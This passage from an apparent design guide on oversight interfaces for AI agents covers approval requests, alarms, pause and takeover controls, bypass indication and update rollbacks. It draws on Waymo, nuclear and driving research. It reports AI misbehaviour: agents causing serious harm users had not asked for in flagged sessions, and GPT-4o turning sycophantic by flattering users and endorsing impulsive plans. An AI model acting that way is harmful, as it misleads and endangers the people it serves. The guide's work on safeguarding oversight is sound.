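Anthropic's auto mode takes the last approach, and became the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. When the filter blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. Anthropic used a model to grade harm in real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their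 own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they did in each. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The filter's mistakes are useful to anyone designing an approval request. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it erase the history. A person who clicks "approve" can make the same mistake, so a request should state exactly what the approval covers. At the shop, the requirement could read:

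> In the normal state, the agents send the overseer no more than six approval requests an hour and hold any others. Each request shows the proposed action, the number and value of the refunds it covers, whether the shop can reverse them, and what will happen if nobody answers within ten minutes. Approval applies only to the refunds listed.

The limit of six an hour comes from the alarm benchmark and needs testing with real overseers. Testers should plant the bad request late in a long shift, when people are most likely to miss it.

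Experienced users seem to move from approving actions to watching for trouble. In Anthropic findings reposted by CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, fully automatic approval rose from roughly 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among experienced users, who also interrupted the agent more often. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. The agent's own questions are therefore an important part of oversight, but an agent can't ask about a mistake it hasn't detected. ONR recommends that systems which assist operators give a clear signal when their performance falls outside preset limits. The refund agents should likewise have to stop at a fixed sum, however confident they are.

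### When every unit asks at once

A company runs 300 delivery robots with 15 remote helpers. Each robot asks for help once an hour, and each request takes two minutes:

*work: 300 × 2 = 600 minutes an hour*

*staff time: 15 × 60 = 900 minutes an hour*

*600 ÷ 900 ≈ 67%*

The helpers are busy only two-thirds of the time, but if the requests arrive at random and independently, a standard queueing formula predicts that about one in ten will have to wait, for an average of 24 seconds.

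Then snow covers the pavements, and every robot needs help six times an hour. The workload rises to 3,600 minutes an hour, or 400% of capacity. The formula no longer applies, because the requests have a common cause and arrive together.

A robot that is waiting for an answer cannot send another request, so the queue eventually stops growing. The 15 helpers can answer 450 requests an hour. If each robot runs for ten minutes between requests, about 75 robots will be moving at any time, 15 will be getting help and 210 will be waiting, with a wait of 28 minutes for each answer. To get back to a workload of 67%, the company would need 90 helpers, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day.

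A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers lost power at one point, and that videos showed robotaxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car may also send a remote worker a request to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a large power cut, and that the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked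 in smaller power cuts. This time, it eventually suspended its ride service and directed its cars to pull over and park.

The city's account is more serious. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports in its summary of a March 2026 hearing that over 1,500 Waymo vehicles stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three vehicles hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and vehicles blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The surge in requests also slowed answers on the hotline for first responders, and the city once waited almost an hour for a response.

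Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote workers it has for each vehicle. Its account gives the number of dark signals but not the number of requests or how long each waited for an answer. Outsiders therefore can't do the staffing calculation for that day, or check whether the company now has enough people for a larger power cut or an earthquake.

Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. It has also given its hotline staff more training and created a system to prioritize urgent problems. The extra information for the cars is probably the most important change, because it removes requests instead of speeding up the answers. Once a helper has confirmed that a district has no power, they should not have to confirm it again at every intersection.

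An interface for a large fleet should let one person answer a group of requests with the same cause together. A wrong answer would then affect hundreds of vehicles, so the remote helper could first apply each answer to a few vehicles, check the results and extend it to the rest, with a limit on the area and an expiry time. The screen should also show how many requests are waiting, how old the oldest is and how fast the queue is growing. A car blocking an ambulance should come before one parked at the kerb, even if the parked car's request arrived first. As the queue approaches a set limit, the software should stop sending out vehicles. The emergency hotline needs its own staff, because the events that overload remote helpers also prompt calls from firefighters.

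For alarm floods in nuclear control rooms, O'Hara and colleagues similarly suggest that designers consider suppressing the sound and flashing of alarms that need no immediate response and do not indicate a threat to safety. The suppressed signals should return automatically once the urgent problems are over, because a busy operator will not remember to ask for them. O'Hara and colleagues also favour giving the most important alarms fixed positions that are always visible, since people recognise a pattern of lights faster than they read a growing list.

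### When data are missing or the interface fails

A screen with no alarms can mean that nothing is wrong or that the alarm system has stopped working. O'Hara and colleagues ask for a prompt indication when the alarm system fails, and report that operators normally run simple tests once a shift. The refund shop could have its alarm software send a signal to the overseer's phone every minute. If the phone received nothing for two minutes, it would sound its own alarm.

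A stopped warehouse feed affects the alarms as well as the display. A detector that treats a missing return as zero will flag every refund, while one that skips incomplete records will flag none. ONR wants interfaces to reveal lost or corrupted data so that a failure doesn't mislead the operator. The detector should report that it cannot check returns, and the screen should list the alarms that no longer work.

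The designers then have to decide what must remain usable after each failure. This table does so for the shop.

| What fails | What the overseer must still see | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse data | Which figures are missing and since when, and the payment provider's totals | The pause command and all alarms based on payments |
| Alarm software | A notice on her phone that the alarms are down | Manual checks of the totals, at an interval set in advance |
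| Her workstation | High-priority alarms on her phone | A pause command on a second device |
| Approval requests | How many refunds are waiting | Agents continue with routine refunds and hold the rest |
| Connection to the agents | Their last known state and its time | A call to the payment provider to block payments |

No single failure should remove two of the protections in this table. Under the nuclear guidelines, this principle applies to alarms, and operators should be able to reach them from more than one screen. A second device is of little use to the shop if it depends on the same login service or internet connection as the first. The shop should also keep the pause procedure on paper.

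The AI system needs a rule for what to do when nobody can answer. Claude Code normally asks the user for help after a set number of blocked actions, but when it runs without a screen for asking, it ends the process at that point instead. Holding a refund for a few hours is also safe. In San Francisco, though, cars that stopped to wait for an answer became a hazard. A car that loses contact with its helpers needs somewhere to wait without blocking the road, and it has to start looking before it reaches the junction.

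Backup equipment also has to work for people who seldom use it. ONR expects operators of nuclear sites to demonstrate that staff can reliably move control to the backup, and to show how authority passes from one person or workstation to another. The shop could test this by disconnecting the overseer's workstation during a simulated refund fault and timing how long she takes to stop the payments from the second device. If she needs three minutes to find that device and log in, she has exceeded the one-minute margin in the original design.

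## Controls for overriding, taking over and handing back

Besides a command that pauses every refund, the overseer and operators need narrower controls for single errors, such as when the agents misjudge one broken lamp. They also need a safe way to hand the work back to the agents afterwards.

### Six ways to intervene

An override replaces or cancels one output or action, so it covers only the first two rows of this table. The entries are invented for the refund shop.

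| Intervention | Scope | Authority | Feedback | Work in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an output | One refund decision | Operator | Old and new decision, with the reason | The agent waits until she saves the correction |
| Cancel an action | One payment | Operator up to $100, overseer above that | "Cancelled" or "already paid", from the payment provider | The payment stops entirely or goes through entirely |
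| Pause a task | All refunds or a chosen group | Overseer | Confirmation that payments have stopped, and the number waiting | Payments already sent go through, and the rest stay in the queue |
| Narrow permissions | What the agents may do, such as paying before a return | Overseer to narrow, refund manager to widen | Current limits on every operator's screen | Claims outside the new limits go to a person |
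| Take over | One claim or a group of claims | Operator for one, overseer for a group | Name of the person in control | The agents stop changing those claims |
| Undo completed work | Refunds already paid | Refund manager | Money recovered and money still missing | The agents cannot pay those claims again |

Authority should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. The overseer can narrow the agents' permissions, because a needless restriction would only make some customers wait longer. The manager should decide when to widen them, because doing so too early could release thousands of wrong payments. Labels should also show what each button affects. "Pause 340 refunds" is clearer than "Stop" beside a customer's name, which could mean one refund or all of them.

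*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) separates interruption, in which a user pauses or stops an agent, from takeover, in which the user works directly in the agent's environment, such as its browser. In either case, designers have to decide what happens to work in progress, which is easy to overlook. The agent could abort at once, finish its current step or reverse what it has done.

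Suppose a refund agent sends $50 and then marks the claim as paid. If the agent is paused between the two steps, the claim still looks unpaid, and the agent pays it again after the restart. Engineers prevent such errors with atomic operations, which happen either completely or not at all. The shop cannot easily combine the provider's payment and its own record update into one atomic operation, so the agents should check every unfinished claim with the payment provider before they resume.

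Some coding agents already have several of these controls. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists an interrupt key, a rewind command and a setting that lets administrators stop people from bypassing permission checks. But rewinding an agent's work cannot recall an email it has sent. The refund shop cannot recall money it has sent either, so its button should read "Request return of $50" instead of "Undo".

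### Control transfer in ISO/IEC TS 8200

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) is an attempt to define precisely what happens when control changes hands. Under TS 8200, a controllable system must show its state to a controller and must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The controller is an authorised person or another external agent, which may be software.

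Each state should mean something for the work, last long enough for people to test it, be observable to qualified people, and be reachable through defined operations. "Paused" meets these conditions at the shop. The designers also need a "pausing" state for the roughly 40 seconds between the overseer's command and the provider's confirmation, because money may still be leaving the account.

A controller acts through control points, such as a switch or a software function. In a transfer, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over, possibly with a confirmation. The transfer alone does not change what the system does. For example, an overseer who has just taken over the payment controls has not yet made or blocked any payments.

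Controlling a system also takes time, energy and materials, and affects the surroundings. ISO/IEC say a transfer of control should stay within reasonable limits and interrupt both sides as little as possible. If the overseer takes over 200 waiting claims and each takes her three minutes, she has ten hours of work. Narrowing the agents' permissions so that only 20 of those claims come to her would reduce this to one hour.

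During the transfer, the overseer may not know whether the agents have stopped, and the software may be unable to detect whether she has read the claim it passed to her. ISO/IEC class uncertain states as unsafe. They suggest that when a change of state fails, the system can return to its original state and either try again or stay there. That makes sense for a failed update, but when a pause fails at the shop, returning to the original state leaves faulty agents paying refunds. The shop needs a different fallback, such as a block by the payment provider.

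The specification also says that designers may never identify every state of a deep learning system. A display with five named states therefore needs a sixth, "unknown", and a rule for what people should do when it appears.

### Who is in control during a takeover

The best measurements of takeovers come from cars. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself and the driver may do something else until the car signals her to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on this handover and describes its sequence. The table below extends that sequence to the hand-back.

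| Step | In control | How confusion can arise |
|---|---|---|
| The car reaches a limit and asks the driver to take over | Car | She thinks the request is a false alarm |
| She puts down her phone and looks at the road | Car | She presses the takeover button before she looks |
| She brakes or steers | Car and driver, briefly | The car and the driver work against each other |
| The car's automation disengages | Driver | She thinks the car is still controlling its speed |
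| She steadies the car | Driver | She thinks the danger is over, but the gap ahead is still shrinking |
| She asks the car to drive again | Driver | She lets go before the car has accepted |
| The car checks that it can drive, accepts and confirms | Car | She mistakes a refusal for a confirmation |

Drivers often act before the automation disengages. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers on real roads, in cars whose drivers must constantly supervise the automation. Where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged in 65.6% of cases. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, but a log that recorded only the disengagement would still give investigators the wrong start time for the driver's response.

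Drivers can also take over before they look back at the road, which leaves nobody watching it. *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover* reports a simulator experiment in which about 18% to 26% of participants did this, compared with less than 2.6% when the car had first asked them to monitor the road. Before handing over a difficult claim, the refund agents could likewise ask an operator to look at it.

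What automation detects may also differ from what a person sees. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 safety-critical cases in which a car was rapidly approaching the vehicle ahead. In 97 of them, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but appeared to be missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. The recordings do not identify the cause, but they suggest that a driver should be able to see which vehicles the car has detected.

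A software agent can get into similar trouble at hand-back. Suppose an operator takes over a claim for a scratched table, agrees with the customer on half the price, and gives the claim back. An agent that resumes its old plan will pay the full price. The shop's requirement could read:

> When an operator takes over a claim, the agents stop changing it and every screen shows her name beside it. She stays in control until she hands it back and the agent confirms both her changes and the current payment status. If the agent does not confirm within one minute, the claim stays with her and her screen shows "not handed back".

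### Reacting and understanding

Liang and colleagues define takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. They cite an analysis of 520 cases from the literature, in which mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72.

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) looked across 129 studies for the causes of differences in takeover time. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower when they had been holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

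An average is a poor design limit because the slowest drivers are the ones most likely to run out of time. University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes a simulator experiment with 26 drivers at 70 mph. According to Wang and Zhou, the non-urgent takeovers in this research took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 mph, or about 31.3 metres a second, the car travels this far:

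*average from the literature: 31.3 × 2.72 ≈ 85 metres*

*slowest takeover: 31.3 × 25.7 ≈ 800 metres*

The 26 drivers had no reason to hurry, so the second figure is too long for an emergency. But the first is too short for many people. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the 2019 meta-analysis used mean times, which don't show how much slower some people were, and did not measure how well people took over.

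A driver can brake almost by reflex, but understanding the situation takes longer because she has to find the other vehicles, judge their speeds and work out where they are going. Lu, Happee and de Winter cite research in which visually distracted drivers needed about seven seconds to regain situation awareness, more than twice the average takeover time.

In another simulator study, *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 drivers had a mean reaction time of 3.12 seconds. Neither the time gap to the vehicle ahead nor that vehicle's acceleration significantly affected reaction time, but both affected how long drivers needed to control the car. A test that measures only the time until the wheel first moves would miss that effect.

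The danger also tends to continue after the driver has control. Wang and Zhou studied 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. They measured time to collision, which is the time until the two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Drivers step in when a situation is getting worse, and the data cannot show what the automation would have done if they had not, so this result does not mean that the takeovers made driving more dangerous.

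Liang and colleagues recommend allowing drivers the time they are predicted to need to take over, plus a buffer. In the studies they compared, the suggested buffer averaged 6 seconds and the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds. But drivers may dismiss a very early takeover request as a false alarm.

Some cars request a takeover too late for the driver to keep them in their lane. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests in which two real vehicles requested a takeover only 0.47 to 0.56 seconds before they left their lane. A driver with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would take control about 2.2 seconds after the car had left its lane.

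None of these times is a sensible limit for software agents. A driver already knows how to drive and can see the road, but an overseer has to reconstruct what an agent has done from its records. People in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues needed nearly nine minutes a task with the most accurate of three summaries. Most refund claims can wait while the overseer reads, whereas a car cannot safely stop on a motorway while its driver thinks. The shop should therefore hold the claim first and transfer control once the operator is ready. The methods from driving research are more useful than its numbers. Testers should report the slowest responses, and time the first click and the correct diagnosis separately.

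### Intervenability

Most of the controls at the shop leave the agents in service. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026), a preprint posted in July, uses "intervenability" for a systematic way to intervene in an automated system. An intervention temporarily alters what the system does, and then the system resumes its usual behaviour. An emergency stop, by contrast, shuts the system down, and a reconfiguration changes it permanently.

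His example is an automatic braking system in trucks. Some drivers switch it off near motorway entrances, where it brakes unnecessarily when cars merge in front of them, and they sometimes forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the system for a set time and signalled when it came back on would remove the need to remember.

Herrmann ranks interventions by the mental effort they require. The easiest is to interrupt a process or reject a decision for a while. It takes more effort to take detailed control or modify one decision, and more still to change data, thresholds or rules temporarily. Experimenting with such changes is harder than making them, and planning them for future cases is harder again. The hardest interventions affect several connected processes at once.

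He then lists seven requirements for the interface:

- People can easily get the information they need to decide whether to intervene and to foresee the effects, without having to remember earlier states.
- Everyone affected can tell when an intervention begins and ends, and who is in control.
- The controls are quick to reach and easy to use.
- People can end an intervention quickly and undo its effects if necessary.
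- The system records interventions and their effects, preferably with the person's reasons.
- People can choose among the levels of intervention that suit the work.
- People can intervene separately in what the system senses, decides and does.

Herrmann states that no empirical studies had derived such requirements. He bases his own on established interface design rules, practical examples and argument, and the levels of effort also come from theory. The text is a preprint of a book chapter with a web reference from February 2024, so this statement may be older than the posting. The grading workshops by Faas and colleagues have since produced design advice, but it is untested and concerns oversight work in general. Herrmann also says that complete intervention interfaces do not exist yet, and that laboratory studies are difficult because the problems are rare and hard to reproduce.

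The requirements are sensible, and most of them agree with nuclear practice, but his rule that interventions end by themselves needs an exception. The rule suits the truck because braking assistance is normally safer than none. If the overseer's pause expired after 30 minutes, however, the faulty agents would start paying refunds again. The timer should instead remind her that the pause is still on, and the agents should stay paused until the manager restarts them.

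### Does easier overriding make a system safer?

An organisation can easily use a checklist to confirm that an override button exists. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts such checklists with tests of whether overseers detect wrong outputs and override them accurately. Accuracy matters because overseers can also override correct outputs.

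Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, just under a quarter of a standard deviation). Combining them tended to hurt performance when the AI was the better of the two and help when the person was. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's models, and cover many kinds of cooperation besides overriding.

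How well people tell wrong outputs from right ones depends largely on whether they can check them. In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only the answers to hard exam questions rejected 45.8% of the wrong answers and 39.6% of the right ones. When Lim, Shin and Hong planted errors in plain-text reasoning, the corresponding rates were 95.5% and 7.7%.

These rates can be used to estimate when overriding would reduce errors. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that people reverse, and *f* the share of right outputs that they reverse. If reversing a wrong output always makes it right, overriding reduces the number of errors when

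*p × c > (1 − p) × f*

The two sides are equal at *p = f ÷ (c + f)*:

*visible errors: 0.077 ÷ (0.955 + 0.077) ≈ 7.5%*

*answers people could not check: 0.396 ÷ (0.458 + 0.396) ≈ 46%*

Even the good checkers would therefore add errors to a system that is wrong less than 7.5% of the time. This figure is only a rough guide, because participants judged outputs but did not replace them, and people who rarely see an error may behave differently from people who see many. But it shows how an easier override could make an accurate system worse, especially if it encourages people to act on weak suspicions.

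The best reply is that errors differ in cost. Suppose that one refund in 200 is wrong, each wrong payment costs the shop $50, and holding a correct refund for a day costs $2 in complaints. An overseer who reviewed 1,000 refunds as well as the participants with visible errors would produce these results:

*wrong payments stopped: 5 × 0.955 × $50 ≈ $239 saved*

*correct refunds held: 995 × 0.077 × $2 ≈ $153 lost*

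She would hold about 77 correct refunds to stop fewer than five wrong ones, and the shop would still save money overall, before her wages. The argument is stronger when a rare failure can kill people. The pilots in the two 737 MAX crashes badly needed to override an automated system, but two crashes barely change a system's average accuracy over thousands of flights. An experiment that scores average performance on routine tasks therefore provides little evidence about the value of a control in such cases.

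Overriding also matters for responsibility. If Sterz and colleagues are right that responsibility requires causal power, an organisation that removes the override because people use it badly may no longer be able to fairly hold anyone at the controls to account.

A reasonable design makes an intervention easy when its effects are easy to reverse. The overseer should be able to hold a refund with one click. She should have to open the evidence and give a reason before paying a claim that the agents have refused, because the shop may never get that money back. If the log shows that 70 of her last 77 holds were needless, the maintainer can look for what misled her before anyone decides to make the hold button harder to press.

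## Interfaces for people who maintain and update the system

When the log shows that the overseer has needlessly held dozens of refunds, the maintainer has to find out why and correct the problem, perhaps by raising an alarm limit, rewording the agents' instructions or installing a new model. Any of these changes can cause a new fault, so the maintainer needs to see what the change does, and the people running the system need to know what he is doing.

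### What maintainers do

The refund agents' behaviour depends on their model, a prompt (written instructions that accompany every claim), permissions, thresholds, and data about orders and returns. Together these make up the configuration, and a change to any part can alter who gets paid. The entries in this table are invented for the shop.

| Task | Information the maintainer needs | Controls he needs |
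|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | Old and new wording side by side, and the claims the change should affect | Save a draft, test it and release it |
| Change permissions or thresholds | Current and previous values, and the alarms that depend on them | A lock on costly settings, and a return to the previous value |
| Update the model | Exact version, known faults, and test results by type of claim | Release to a chosen share of claims |
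| Update data | Source, date and differences from the last version | Replace or restore one dataset |
| Test | Which safeguards are off, and whether any action can reach a real customer | Start and stop tests on dummy accounts |
| Investigate a fault | Everything the agent received and did, and recent changes | Replay a claim without paying it |
| Watch for drift | Error rates by month, type of claim and version | Set a warning limit and request a larger sample |
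| Roll back | The last configuration that worked, and every change since | Restore that whole configuration with one command |
| Repair the oversight interface | Which displays, alarms and controls have failed, and what has replaced them | Take one part out of service while the others keep working |

The nuclear guidelines by O'Hara and colleagues give similar advice on the adjustment controls inside electronic equipment. Maintainers should see the effect of an adjustment as they make it. A control should have a scale if they may need to return it quickly to an earlier setting, and sensitive controls should have a lock. If one adjustment affects another, labels should show the order in which to make the adjustments.

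Before the maintainer saves a proposed threshold, the shop's software could apply it to last week's claims. This could show him, for example, that lowering the limit for automatic payment from $100 to $60 would send 900 more claims a day to the customer service staff.

Rolling back is harder than it looks because the parts of a configuration depend on each other. Restoring last month's model but leaving this month's prompt in place creates a combination that nobody has tested. For circuit boards, O'Hara and colleagues say that two modules should fit the same socket only if they do the same job. The shop's software could likewise block the maintainer from loading a model and a prompt that have not passed their tests together.

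To detect drift, maintainers need a display that covers a longer period than they need for a sudden fault. If one refund in 200 is wrong, the overseer will find about 1.4 wrong refunds a week in a daily sample of 40. If the error rate doubles, the overseer will find about 2.8, a difference that could easily be chance. Over 30 days the figures are 6 and 12, and the difference is less likely to be chance. A chart of monthly totals would therefore show drift more clearly than a daily one.

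### Bypass indication and maintainability

The NRC expects a plant's interface to support inspection, maintenance, testing and repair of both the equipment and the interface. Work on the interface must not interfere with running the plant. For example, maintenance tags should not cover the operators' displays, as one did at Three Mile Island. Companies also have to explain how staff will update the interface, make temporary changes such as new alarm limits, and create their own displays.

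Under the rules on bypass indication, when someone disables a safety function, a display in the main control room has to show this automatically, along with the systems the function controls. Staff must still follow written procedures for recording bypasses, but the display has to work without them. This makes sense because a maintainer who forgets to record a bypass may also forget to remove it. The displays should let staff judge whether they may keep the reactor running, and staff need a way to confirm that the function is properly back in service. If several reactors share a safety system, every affected control room has to show the bypass.

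These rules come from the agency's Regulatory Guide 1.47, and NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* identified no issues with the current version. The right-hand column of the next table lists requirements for the shop, inferred from these rules and related advice from O'Hara and colleagues. The nuclear documents concern reactors and electronic cabinets and contain no tests on AI systems.

| Nuclear practice | Inferred requirement for the refund agents |
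|---|---|
| An automatic display shows each disabled safety function | The overseer's screen shows any filter, limit or alarm that is off, who turned it off and when |
| The display also shows which systems the function controls | The notice lists the agents and types of claim that have lost protection |
| Staff can judge whether operation may continue | The notice gives the limits that apply while the safeguard is off, or tells her to pause |
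| Staff can confirm the return to service | "On" appears only after the safeguard has blocked a dummy claim that it ought to block |
| All units that share a function receive the indication | If the chat agents use the same filter, their overseer sees the notice too |
| Staff can check that the indicator itself works | The maintainer regularly disables a safeguard on the test system and checks that the notice appears |
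| Maintenance and operating displays are separate | The maintainer's tools have their own screens and login, and the overseer can read the current configuration but not edit it |
| Repairs do not obstruct operation | He never updates the overseer's workstation and her backup device at the same time |

Suppose the maintainer turns off the check for returned goods while he repairs the warehouse feed. A message to the overseer may sit unread, and a note in his own records would not reach her. Her screen should take the status directly from the running software and show something like this:

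> The return check has been OFF since 14:05 for repair of the warehouse feed. This affects all claims under $100. The alarm for refunds without a return is not working. Agents may not pay a claim before a person has checked the return. The engineer on duty is at ext. 214.

Overseers may stop reading bypass notices if several are always on the screen. The remedy is fewer bypasses, since a notice that people can permanently dismiss would bring back the original problem. O'Hara and colleagues recommend that software set up the bypasses for a routine test automatically, tell the operators about them, and remove them when the test ends. Removing a bypass at the end of a test is safer than at a fixed time, because a repair may take longer than planned. If maintenance has disabled any automatic fault checks, staff should run those checks before the equipment goes back into service.

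Repairing the oversight interface takes away the overseer's view of everything else, so this repair needs the most care. O'Hara and colleagues want staff to receive an immediate indication when equipment loses its backup, which should stay visible until the backup returns. If the overseer's second device is out for repair, her main screen should show this until the repair is finished, and the maintainer should not work on that screen in the meantime.

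### Telling a test from the live system

A maintainer often has a test system and the live system open side by side. A command to pay 500 claims is harmless in one and expensive in the other. Engineers call such a slip a mode error, an action that would be right in one mode but takes place in another. O'Hara and colleagues describe four ways to prevent it, and each has an equivalent at the shop, again by inference:

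- Eliminate the mode. The test system has no credentials for the payment account, so nobody can pay a real customer from it.
- Make the modes distinct. Every live screen has a red border and the word "LIVE", and test screens have neither.
- Require different inputs. A bulk payment on the live system needs a code that the test system does not use.
- Coordinate the inputs. A command that does something harmless in one system never does serious damage in the other.

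Eliminating the mode is by far the strongest of these options for an AI system, because a software agent also acts in the test environment. A red border may stop the maintainer, but it won't stop an agent that has working credentials or an open internet connection. An agent under test may also treat a real website as part of the test.

The interface can still help people check the isolation. Before a test starts, the screen should list the accounts, networks and outside services that the agents can reach, based on an attempt to reach them, because a label in a settings file shows only what someone intended. If the attempt reaches the real payment provider, the test should not start.

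### One update from start to finish

The current refund agents often misread photos of damaged goods, and the supplier has released a new model. The table shows the eight steps of the update.

| Step | Maintainer | What the overseer must see | What the operator must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Copies the live configuration to a test system with no access to money | "Update in preparation, live agents unchanged" | No change |
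| Change | Installs the model and adjusts the prompt | A list of the changes and the engineer's name | No change |
| Test | Runs dummy claims, including ones with planted faults | Any live safeguard that is off for the test | A notice if the test slows the service |
| Compare | Runs both versions on the same past claims | Differences by type of claim | A sample of the differences, to comment on |
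| Authorise | Sends the results and the rollback plan to the refund manager | The decision, its conditions, and the limits that trigger a rollback | The release date and what will change |
| Release | Gives the new version 5% of claims | Separate totals for each version | The version that handled each claim |
| Observe | Looks for errors and raises the share in stages | Alarms set for the new version, and a rollback command | A button for reporting an odd decision |
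| Restore | Removes temporary settings and checks every safeguard | Confirmation that each safeguard works | "Update complete" |

Testing alone cannot show that the update is safe. A fault that affects 0.3% of claims has a reasonable chance of escaping 1,000 randomly chosen test claims:

*0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%*

With 5,000 claims a day, that fault would produce 15 wrong decisions daily. Planted faults help with problems that someone has thought of, and a gradual release helps with the others.

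Suppose both versions decide the same 2,000 past claims and disagree on 80. People need to review only those 80 to tell which version is better, though they will miss errors that both versions make. The new version is right on 50 and the old one on 30, so the new version would make 20 fewer errors. However, 24 of the 30 claims it gets wrong are in Portuguese. If the screen groups the errors by language, the manager can approve the update for every language except Portuguese.

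Releasing the new version to 5% of claims buys time. In the earlier example, a bad update cost the shop $600 a minute and reached the $6,000 limit in ten minutes. If the same fault affects only 5% of claims, the figures are:

*$600 × 5% = $30 a minute*

*$6,000 ÷ $30 a minute = 200 minutes*

But the shop's alarm goes off at $100 a minute, so it would not sound. The new version needs its own alarm, for example one that sounds when 30 minutes include three refunds without a return. The fault produces 0.6 wrong refunds a minute, so this alarm would sound after about five minutes. The overseer then needs six more minutes to notice it, diagnose the fault and stop the payments, which leaves a margin of 189 minutes instead of one.

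She should be able to send all claims back to the old version without asking permission, for the same reason she can pause payments. The rollback screen has to show what happens to claims the new version has started but not finished. The safest choice is to hold them for a person, since the old version may not be able to read the new one's notes. The screen should also list every claim the new version decided, so that people can find and correct its mistakes.

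During the release, the maintainer may have raised an alarm limit or given himself extra access. These temporary settings are easy to forget once the new version handles all the claims and everything appears to work, so the software should keep the update open until he has removed each one.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI published an account of the episode on 2 May that gives this timeline:

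| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable, and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | It starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks that together these changes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

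OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good before the release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' vague objection, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI attributes the problem to its training changes, the lack of a sycophancy evaluation, and the weight it gave to the evidence. Nobody had measured sycophancy, so a better dashboard could not have displayed a score for it. OpenAI's account doesn't describe the interfaces its staff used, so it provides no evidence that an interface caused the problem.

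When a manager authorises a release, the approval screen could list testers' objections beside the scores and require the manager to answer each one in writing. It could also list the known kinds of bad behaviour that no test has covered. OpenAI has since said that it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence is qualitative.

The rollback also shows the value of having both a quick remedy and a complete one. The prompt change reduced the problem within hours, while the full rollback took a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. A maintainer's screen should therefore show how long each remedy is expected to take, and people should rehearse the slow one.

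### Handing unfinished work to the next shift

Maintenance often lasts longer than a shift, and the incoming shift may not know which work is unfinished. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in 1990.

The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that comes from natural gas. During the day, one pump was out of service for maintenance, and contractors had removed its safety valve for testing. They could not refit the valve before the evening, so a metal plate covered the opening. At about 9:45 p.m., the other pump stopped and would not restart.

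The night crew knew that the first pump was due for maintenance but not that its valve was missing. The inquiry concluded that they had probably tried to start the pump, and that condensate had leaked past the plate and ignited. The inquiry could not be certain because the fire had destroyed most of the physical evidence and killed key witnesses.

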